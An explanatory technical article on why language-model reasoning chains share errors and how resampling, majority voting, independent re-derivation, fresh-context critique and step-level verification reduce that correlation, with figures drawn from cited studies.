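# Decorrelating AI reasoning chains: resampling, independent re-derivation, fresh-context critique and step-level verification

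## What does it mean for chains of reasoning to be correlated?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work on a hard question by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a chain of reasoning, which many researchers call a chain of thought. A chain can run to thousands of words, and a mistake near its start can lead to a wrong conclusion. Having the model try several times, or having a second model check the work, helps only to the extent that the attempts and checks fail independently. Decorrelating chains of reasoning means arranging the work so that failure in one attempt or check predicts failure in the others as little as possible.

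### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes in all the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", the next prediction starts from "So long and thanks for all". The model may write a correction later, but "all" stays in the context that every later prediction depends on.

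Because of the random draw, the same question yields a different chain each time. One complete attempt is a sample. A setting named temperature controls how widely samples spread. The model first computes a score *u* for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

In the textbook's example, a temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Raising the temperature therefore gives unlikely words a better chance, but the most likely word stays the same at every setting. Users cannot always adjust the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models, for example, return an error when developers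 set it to anything other than the default.

### Why early steps weigh on later ones

Each step of a chain becomes context for the steps that follow, so if the first step is wrong, the later steps have to overcome it. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often two small open models recovered from a wrong first step. They drew 64 samples on each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, excluded the problems that a model always or never solved, and made the model answer straight after its first step. In one model, accuracy at the end of the chain fell by 40% on average when that early answer was wrong, and the other model showed the same pattern. Difficulty could explain some of this drop, since a hard problem tends to make both the early and final answers wrong, but a gap of at least 33% remained among problems of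 similar difficulty. A second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. Liao and colleagues started the chain with either correct reasoning or the same reasoning with its result shifted by 1 or 10. The altered number cut final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other.

Chains do recover, however. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) follows 100 cases in which a model's usual snap answer was 2 and the correct answer was 3. The probability of answering 2 shrank gradually with each further sentence of reasoning. The model ended up right in all of these cases, so they show what recovery looks like but not how common it is. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a picture consistent with both results, in which each step multiplies the existing error by some factor. The error fades where the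 factor is below one and can grow where it is above one. They offer this as an aid to thinking, and nobody has measured such a factor.

There is also a well-known argument that long chains are hopeless. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens would be free of error only 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens carry little risk, because grammar and the surrounding text all but settle them. On their account reliability depends on a small number *k* of key tokens among the *n* in the text:

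P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on all other tokens. With 20 key tokens at a 1% error rate and no errors elsewhere, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 82% of the time. The formula combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on a single task. It does fit the AIME result, where changing one number made most chains fail. After an error at a key token, the text that follows tends to be fluent and consistent with the error, which makes the error hard to spot from inside the chain.

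### Random slips and shared bias

Suppose someone asks a model whether a man did wrong in the following case. He promised a dying friend that he would scatter her ashes at sea, but he left them in a cupboard, and nobody ever found out. In one attempt, the model argues that breaking a promise is wrong when it hurts somebody, that the dead feel nothing, and that the man therefore did no wrong. In another, it starts with a missed lunch appointment, which it says is wrong because it wastes an hour of the other person's time. It then argues that the man wasted none of his dead friend's time, and again concludes that he did no wrong. The second attempt also mistakenly calls the friend the man's sister.

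The detail about the sister is a random slip. A third attempt would probably not repeat it, and anyone who compares the two texts will notice it. Both attempts also assume, without defending it, that a broken promise matters only through the harm it does. Comparing them doesn't expose this assumption, because they agree on it. This is shared bias, and it causes correlated errors, meaning that if one attempt is wrong, another is more likely to be wrong too, often in the same way.

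Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being wrong on four fifths of all questions, and an 80% chance on the remaining fifth, where the model has a bias. Over all questions, an attempt is then wrong 20% of the time. If errors were independent, a second attempt would still be wrong 20% of the time after a wrong first attempt. Instead, it is wrong 65% of the time, because a wrong first attempt makes it more likely that the question is one where the model is biased. Neither attempt influences the other, and on any single question their errors are independent. The correlation arises across questions because both attempts have the same chance of error on a given question, and that chance varies from question to question.

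Statisticians separate the two parts of error in a formula that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply to language models:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick different options on different attempts. Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question on most of their tasks, which included science questions and programming. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is encouraging for resampling, since averaging over many attempts reduces variance, though it doesn't reduce bias. In the same experiments, larger models made fewer errors on easy questions, but a greater share of those errors was consistent across attempts. Cai and colleagues use the distinction between bias and variance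 to propose, as a hypothesis, that the problem should be reformulated when every sample sets it up in the same wrong way, because further samples will probably repeat the setup.

### Where shared errors come from

Two attempts can make the same error because they share text, come from the same model, or answer the same framing of the question.

Shared text is the most obvious case. A second attempt in the same conversation has the first attempt in its context. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested four open models on small logic puzzles that had several correct solutions. With one of these models, they left an earlier answer in the conversation and asked again. The share of answers that repeated the earlier one rose by 15 percentage points when it was the answer the model gives by always choosing the most likely token, and by 33 points when it was another valid answer.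 The repeated answers were all correct, but an earlier mistake can have the same effect because the mechanism doesn't depend on the answer being correct.

A new conversation removes the old text but keeps the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's probabilities. On puzzles with six correct solutions, each model's most frequent solution made up 58 to 72% of its valid answers. Choosing evenly among the six would have made that share about 26%. When Hou and Tang added facts that singled out a rare solution, the models produced it at least 95% of the time on average. The models could therefore find the rare solutions but favoured others. This makes agreement among samples weak evidence that no alternative exists.

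Switching to another model changes the weights but often leaves the answer the same. Pairs of the three main models in these experiments had the same favourite on 63 to 81% of the puzzles, against roughly 30% if one of the two had chosen evenly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this pattern, because good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such cases would make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes of models that make few real ones. The rate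 was higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Framing includes the wording of the question, the order of its parts and its assumptions. The models in the puzzle experiments behaved as if they filled in the most constrained item first, tried values in the order the puzzle listed them, and reported the first complete solution. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values, the share of answers matching the solution that this rule now predicted rose by 42 to 49 points. Telling the models to choose at random barely changed how widely their answers were spread. Raising the temperature by 0.25 widened the spread by 2 to 9 points on their scale, while relabelling and shuffling the puzzle for each request widened it by 28 to 39, with hardly any loss of correct answers. The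 puzzles were tiny and most of the models small, so the numbers may not hold for long arguments. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that random sampling alone does much to counter a framing that every sample shares.

### Four ways to depend less on one chain

*Self-consistency* samples several chains from one model and returns the most common final answer. It works when mistakes lead to different wrong answers and the right answer recurs.

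*Independent re-derivation* means solving the problem again from the question alone and comparing the answer with the earlier chain's. The second attempt may use another method, another model or a reworded question. If the two answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

In *fresh-context critique*, a model instance looks for faults in a finished text without having seen the conversation behind it. The critic sees no earlier answer of its own, but it is still exposed to the text's assumptions.

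In *step-level verification*, a model checks each step of a chain in turn, usually to find the first wrong one. This can be a general model prompted to check steps or a process reward model, which is trained to score them.

| Method | Shared text | Shared weights | Shared framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Removes it: each chain starts from the question | Leaves them | Leaves it |
| Independent re-derivation | Removes it | Leaves them, unless a different model does the work | Leaves it, unless someone rewords the question |
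| Fresh-context critique | Removes the conversation, leaves the finished text | Leaves them, unless the critic is a different model | Leaves most of it: the critic takes it in with the text |
| Step-level verification | Leaves it: the judge reads the chain | Leaves them, unless the judge is a different or separately trained model | Leaves it |

The entries follow from what each model instance reads and which weights it runs on, and they do not show how large any benefit is. Shared text is the easiest to remove, because doing so only requires a new conversation. Using a different model removes shared weights but not the habits that models have in common. Under all four methods, the chains still share the question's framing unless somebody deliberately changes the question.

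### Questions without an answer key

Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from mathematics, science and code, where a benchmark supplies either a reference answer (a known correct answer that a program uses to grade each attempt) or a set of tests that the code must pass. Many questions have neither. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question roughly as one where nobody has realistic access to a correct answer or a widely accepted method for settling the matter, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Ethics, free will and the nature of consciousness are the standard examples.

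A question can be unsolved without being conceptual. It is a mathematical question whether there is a fast method for factoring large numbers, because a proof would settle it, and experiments can settle whether a chemical causes cancer. Some subjects, such as voting theory, include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. A proof can settle whether a given set of axioms contradicts itself, but what properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

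The difference matters because researchers usually test a method by counting right answers before and after applying it. Hägele and colleagues note that bias is only defined relative to a target. On open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much models' answers varied from sample to sample, but not their bias. The same holds for the man with the ashes. If 95 of 100 samples say he did no wrong, the count shows that the model strongly favors that answer, but not whether the answer reflects insight or a shared mistake.

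Cooper and colleagues respond by grading arguments instead of conclusions, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the merits of an argument. Their example is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Few people would expect to settle whether it is true, but both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being has little force against someone who defends the view only for finite cases. Similarly, two readers who disagree about promises to the dead could still agree that both of the model's attempts assumed, without argument, that a promise matters only if breaking it harms someone.

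## Why not ask the model to check its work in the same conversation?

The easiest way to check a chain of reasoning is to ask the model, in the same conversation, whether it made a mistake, but the chain that may be wrong is then still in the context. Experiments since 2023 show that a wrong attempt in the context shifts later reasoning towards it, sometimes even after the model has correctly judged it to be wrong. The effect is large in many open models and much smaller in the strongest closed models tested the same way.

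### Snowballing and failed self-correction

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given US state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and explained afterwards. When the first word was wrong, the explanation contained a false claim that supported it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

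Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore made most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, rather than because they lacked the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues named this hallucination snowballing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed most of the wrong answers, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false claim that it recognised when shown it separately.

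*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) finds a similar pattern in long factual answers from Qwen3, a newer model family. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.28 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Part of this effect arises because a model that knows little about a topic makes many unsupported claims about it. Among answers with both supported and unsupported claims, where the model knew at least something, the factors were 1.08 and 1.71.

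Asking 2023 models to review their answers did not fix such errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only slightly on the same problems, from 75.9% to 74.7%, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed a math answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

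Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of reference answers. The program stopped the review as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on GSM8K, but anyone who already has the reference answer doesn't need the model's. Without outside feedback, the model has to choose whether to keep its answer, and these models chose badly. Repeating the request may not help either. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that 21% of the faults reported by a second review in the same session were real, compared with 26% for a single review.

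### Contextual drag

The most thorough study of how a wrong attempt affects the next one is *Contextual Drag* by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They tested 11 models that reason at length before answering on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of multiple-choice questions, one coding task and one number puzzle. Because of the cost, they tested the three closed models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini Pro, only on the mathematics.

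For each task, Cheng and colleagues had the open models solve every problem and picked the three that did best. They kept only problems on which these three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. Good open models can solve such problems but often don't, so a second attempt can help most there. They used the three models' wrong solutions as drafts. Each of the 11 models attempted every remaining problem with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. When they gave a model a draft, they asked it to check the draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. In a further test, they told the model that the draft's answer was wrong.

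The table gives the accuracy of six of the models on the problems from the 2024 AIME.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
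| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost two thirds of its accuracy when given a single wrong draft, while GPT-5 lost almost none. The AIME subset has only ten problems, so each one changes accuracy by ten percentage points. This small sample matters little for the open models, because they show the same pattern on larger sets. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, fell from 58.9% to 22.7% on 569 general-knowledge questions. There is less evidence on closed models, because the four mathematics sets contain only 60 problems in total. Across those 60, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 83% with one wrong draft, a difference of about two problems.

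Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the longer prompt can't be the main reason wrong drafts lowered it. Wrong drafts can also do harm when another model wrote them. For the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B was given drafts from two Nemotron models and Qwen3-32B, pasted into a new conversation. The harm here comes from having the wrong solution in the context, and a new conversation removes that solution only if nobody copies it across.

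Telling models to check the draft had mixed effects. On 21 competition problems from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B solved 58.6% with no draft, 42.3% with a wrong draft and no instruction to check it, and 20.5% with a wrong draft and the instruction. The instruction therefore accounts for more than half of this model's drop. On graduate-level science questions, the instruction raised Nemotron-32B's score with a draft from 39.4% to 49.4%, still below the 66.8% it scored with no draft.

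#### Copying the structure of a mistake

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models took from the drafts. In this game, a player must combine four whole numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number once. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of single-node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

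With the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 4) × 6 + 1 = 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives the correct solution, (8 − 4) × 6 × 1 = 24. A small distance between two attempts therefore shows that the second was built like the first, but not that it is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues found that solutions a model wrote after reading a draft were consistently closer to that draft than solutions the same model wrote without seeing it. This held when they stopped telling the model it could reuse sound ideas from the draft, and when they told it the draft was wrong. So a second attempt made after reading the first differs from it less than the new wording might suggest.

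#### Why a warning is not enough

The effect persists even when the model is told that the draft is wrong, as the last column of the table shows. Nemotron-32B recovered more than half of its loss, GPT-OSS-20B recovered none, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. The exception was general-knowledge questions, where five of the six models tested with labelled drafts scored higher than with no draft. Those questions have four options, and a draft labelled as wrong rules out one of them, which may explain part of the gain.

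Cheng and colleagues also looked at only the attempts in which the model had correctly identified the draft as wrong. In these, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on the AIME problems, better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, far below its 51.9% with no draft. This comparison favors the models because it includes only attempts in which the checking succeeded. Even so, it shows that a model can correctly reject a solution and still do worse on the problem than if it had not read that solution.

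Two remedies helped, and both bring the model closer to a fresh start. In the first, the model writes a strategy without seeing the draft, then uses it to select the useful steps from the draft. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the science questions from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored with no draft. The second remedy trains the model to start over whenever it finds an error in a draft. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems but by only two points on the 2025 problems, and the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

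*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related effect in small models that work as agents, calling other programs. After a call failed, the models tended to repeat it, and seeing the error message made this more likely. Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Describing the fault may therefore be a better way to carry over a lesson from a failed attempt than pasting in the attempt itself.

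#### Repeated refinement against voting

Many systems have a model improve its answer in rounds, with each answer serving as the draft for the next. Cheng and colleagues ran this procedure 16 times with GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with self-consistency, which takes a vote over separate samples. Accuracy fell gradually over the rounds of refinement but rose steadily with voting as the number of samples grew. Here the drafts were the model's own and could be right or wrong, as in ordinary use. However, the comparison covers only one model, which was among those that wrong drafts hurt most.

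Huang and colleagues had found the same ranking in 2023 with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. With nine GPT-3.5 responses per problem, debate solved 83.0% of GSM8K problems, while voting, in which no attempt sees another's mistakes, solved 88.2%.

### The self-correction blind spot

In the draft experiments, the wrong solution always appeared in the user's message. In a real conversation it appears in the model's own earlier reply, which makes some models less likely to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. In one example, the model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 was 3, but when its own reply began with "The answer is 3", it stopped there.

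Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's reply) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, on test sets ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model does correct the error when it comes from the user.

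The likely cause is training data. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in collections of example answers used for training. The typical example contained none in ordinary collections and 30 to 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from such a collection cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

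These figures are for errors that Tsui inserted, so they don't mean that a model would catch two thirds of its own mistakes if a user pointed to them. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Models often can't recognise their own mistakes, whether those appear in the model's turn or the user's.

### Do reasoning models now correct themselves?

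Much of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced. Developers now train models to reason at length, and these models often backtrack and try another route. If they do this reliably, a separate check adds little. Tsui's own results support this objection, since the blind spot was small in reasoning models and in some cases slightly negative.

The best evidence for it comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They interrupted the chains of nine open reasoning models at various points, inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or one of several other disturbances, and had the model continue eight times from there. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Two of the larger models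 kept more than 99% of their accuracy even after as many as five wrong steps were inserted, with some reasoning between one and the next. Errors inserted early did more harm than late ones.

Expressions of doubt seem to matter for recovery. About 15% of the sentences in these chains normally question what came before, and that share rose sharply after an insertion. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the chain without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other intervention, including inserting false facts.

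This is good evidence that the models can recover, but the test was mild. It used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and the inserted text was not the model's own and was often plainly out of place. A model's own mistake on a hard problem fits the surrounding reasoning much better. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, altered numbers in otherwise sound reasoning did far more harm.

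Recovery from errors that arise naturally is less common. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares models trained for long reasoning with ordinary ones. On a set of mathematics problems, when a chain contained a detected failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On a set of logic questions in everyday language, the ordinary models recovered more often.

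In *TuringSpace* (2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues gave models visual puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen. They examined all 293 failed attempts in one run of the test by three large open models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. They chose open models because outsiders can read their full reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the decisive wrong belief in each attempt, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample of 50.

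In 68% of the failed attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned it in 89.4% of the attempts but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first belief. One puzzle asked where a falling block would land. The model computed the right cell, stated it as its conclusion, and then submitted the cell it had picked first. In 74% of all the failed attempts, the model also described a detail that fitted its belief but was not on the screen.

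Ding and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures leave out attempts in which a model dropped its wrong belief and solved the puzzle. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) has the opposite bias because it covers 119 successful attempts by models at ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It finds that the models later corrected 451 of the 593 wrong conclusions they had accepted, or 76%. The overall rate of correction must lie between the two figures, and it surely varies with the model and the task.

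Asking a model how sure it is also isn't enough. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models rate their confidence out of five. The average was 4.87 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones, so the ratings barely separate the two. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations separated them far better. The activations therefore contain information about errors that the stated confidence mostly leaves out, although Yuan and colleagues could not use it to correct the errors.

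The objection is therefore partly right. Reasoning models do catch many of their mistakes, and the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little when they read a wrong solution. Newer closed models may lose less still. But corrections can depend on feedback from outside the model's own text. In the visual puzzles, the few models that switched to the correct belief almost always did so after the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can test a conclusion by acting on it, and code that fails its tests gives similar feedback. A model that rereads its argument about the ashes has only its own text to go by, and in that text, harm is already the only thing that can make a broken promise wrong.

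## How does voting over resampled chains work, and when does it fail?

Self-consistency samples several reasoning chains separately and picks the most common final answer. No chain is given another as input, so a wrong chain can't affect the others. The vote only requires a program to extract and count the final answers. The method can still do harm, because the most common answer may be wrong.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method and wrote its rule as

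result = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of chain *i*, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 if it isn't. The sum counts the votes for *a*, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes, so only the chains' final answers affect the result. If five chains end in 42, 40, 42, 17 and 36, the program returns 42. People usually call this a majority vote, although an answer can win with less than half the votes, as 42 does here with two out of five.

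Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. They drew 40 chains per question from each of several models. On the GSM8K school math problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4%, while the weakest model's rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method needs no extra training or second model, but it requires answers that a program can compare and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

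### The arithmetic of independent votes

The Condorcet jury theorem, from the 18th century, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that every voter picks one option, that all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that they vote independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

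For nine voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that at least five of them are right is

P(majority right) = Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of nine. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. With 101 voters, the figure is 98%. The same formula also works against the group. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, nine voters are right 27% of the time and 101 voters about 2% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever way the voters lean.

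Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used 256 chains from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. A single chain was right about 27% of the time. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote was right on 45%. In the remaining cases where the vote was right, the correct answer won because the wrong chains were split among different answers.

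### Correlation across questions

Resampled chains meet Condorcet's condition of independence on any single problem, but not across problems. Bay and Yearick tested independence within a problem by comparing five sampling sessions on the same set of problems. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce, and they estimated a within-problem correlation of 0.0007.

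The condition fails across questions because the model favors the wrong answer on some of them. In the earlier example of a model with a bias on a fifth of all questions, a single chain is right 80% of the time. If nine votes were independent across all questions, the majority would be right 98% of the time. With the bias and only two possible answers, it is right 80.4% of the time. Voting raises accuracy from 95% to almost 100% on the easy questions but cuts it from 20% to 2% on the biased ones, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

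Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a lean of this kind is enough to explain why chains agree on wrong answers. They took several batches of samples for each question and used all but one to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and compared the result with the remaining batch. For five open models with up to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 59 to 78% on the AIME mathematics problems. The GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, while the open models all got the same treatment, so the unexplained part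 may come from the prompts rather than the model.

### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for the value of correlated answers, which they developed for cases such as several interviews in one household. Suppose *N* votes each have variance *v*, and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

v · [1 + (N − 1) · r] / N

The average of *M* independent votes would have variance v/M. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of votes:

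N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

With a correlation r of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones and 64 votes are worth 3.2. No number of votes is worth more than 1/r, which is 3.3 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to a panel of nine different models and finds that their votes are worth two independent ones.

The formula is exact for an average. Bay and Yearick used it to ask how precisely repeated sampling measures a model's accuracy on a benchmark. They found correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 across problems in two Llama models. At that level, 10,000 chains per problem measure the model's overall accuracy about as precisely as two independent ones. To measure a model more precisely, it is therefore better to add problems than samples.

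For a majority vote, however, the formula is only a heuristic. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts the effective number into an approximate version of Condorcet's calculation:

P(majority right) ≈ Φ( (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p) / N_eff) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6, r = 0.3 and very many votes, this gives 65%. But the true figure depends on how the correlation arises. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes voters who all copy one common vote on some occasions and vote independently on the rest. If they copy 30% of the time, the correlation is 0.3, and a large majority is right 88% of the time. Now suppose that each vote is right 87% of the time on half the questions and 33% of the time on the other half. A single vote is again right 60% of the time and the correlation is again 0.3, but a large majority is right on only half the questions,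 which is worse than a single vote. Resampled chains are much closer to this case than to the copying voters. The effective number of votes is a useful warning that 64 chains are not 64 opinions, but it can't show whether voting will help. That depends on how often the model's most common answer is the right one.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but voting also depends on whether the remaining mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead used the open Qwen3 models, in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The experiment tested Qwen3 models with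 8 and 32 billion parameters, and added two Olmo and two Gemma models as a wider check. Counting each Qwen3 model once with reasoning on and once with it off makes eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

Althoubi measured scatter with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are the same. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which nₐ are the particular answer *a*, it is

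C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose three of eight chains are right and the other five answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. It would be 1 if all five had answered 12, and 0 if all five had differed. The table gives the average over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
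|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (school competition mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options per question) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. On the mathematics sets, where a model can write any number, the models also gave fewer different answers with reasoning on. The smaller model gave 522 different answers on MATH-500 with reasoning off and 339 with it on. On the multiple-choice sets, the models used every option in both settings, but with reasoning on, more of their wrong answers were the same option.

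The difference could arise because a model with reasoning on fails only on the harder problems, and harder problems may have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems left. The other nine all went the same way, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. Several of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is their consistent direction. The comparisons cover only two sizes of one model family.

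On MATH-500, going from one chain to eight and voting removed 25% of the errors both for the four reasoning models and for the other four. Accuracy rose less for the reasoning models, by an average of 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, because they made far fewer errors to begin with.

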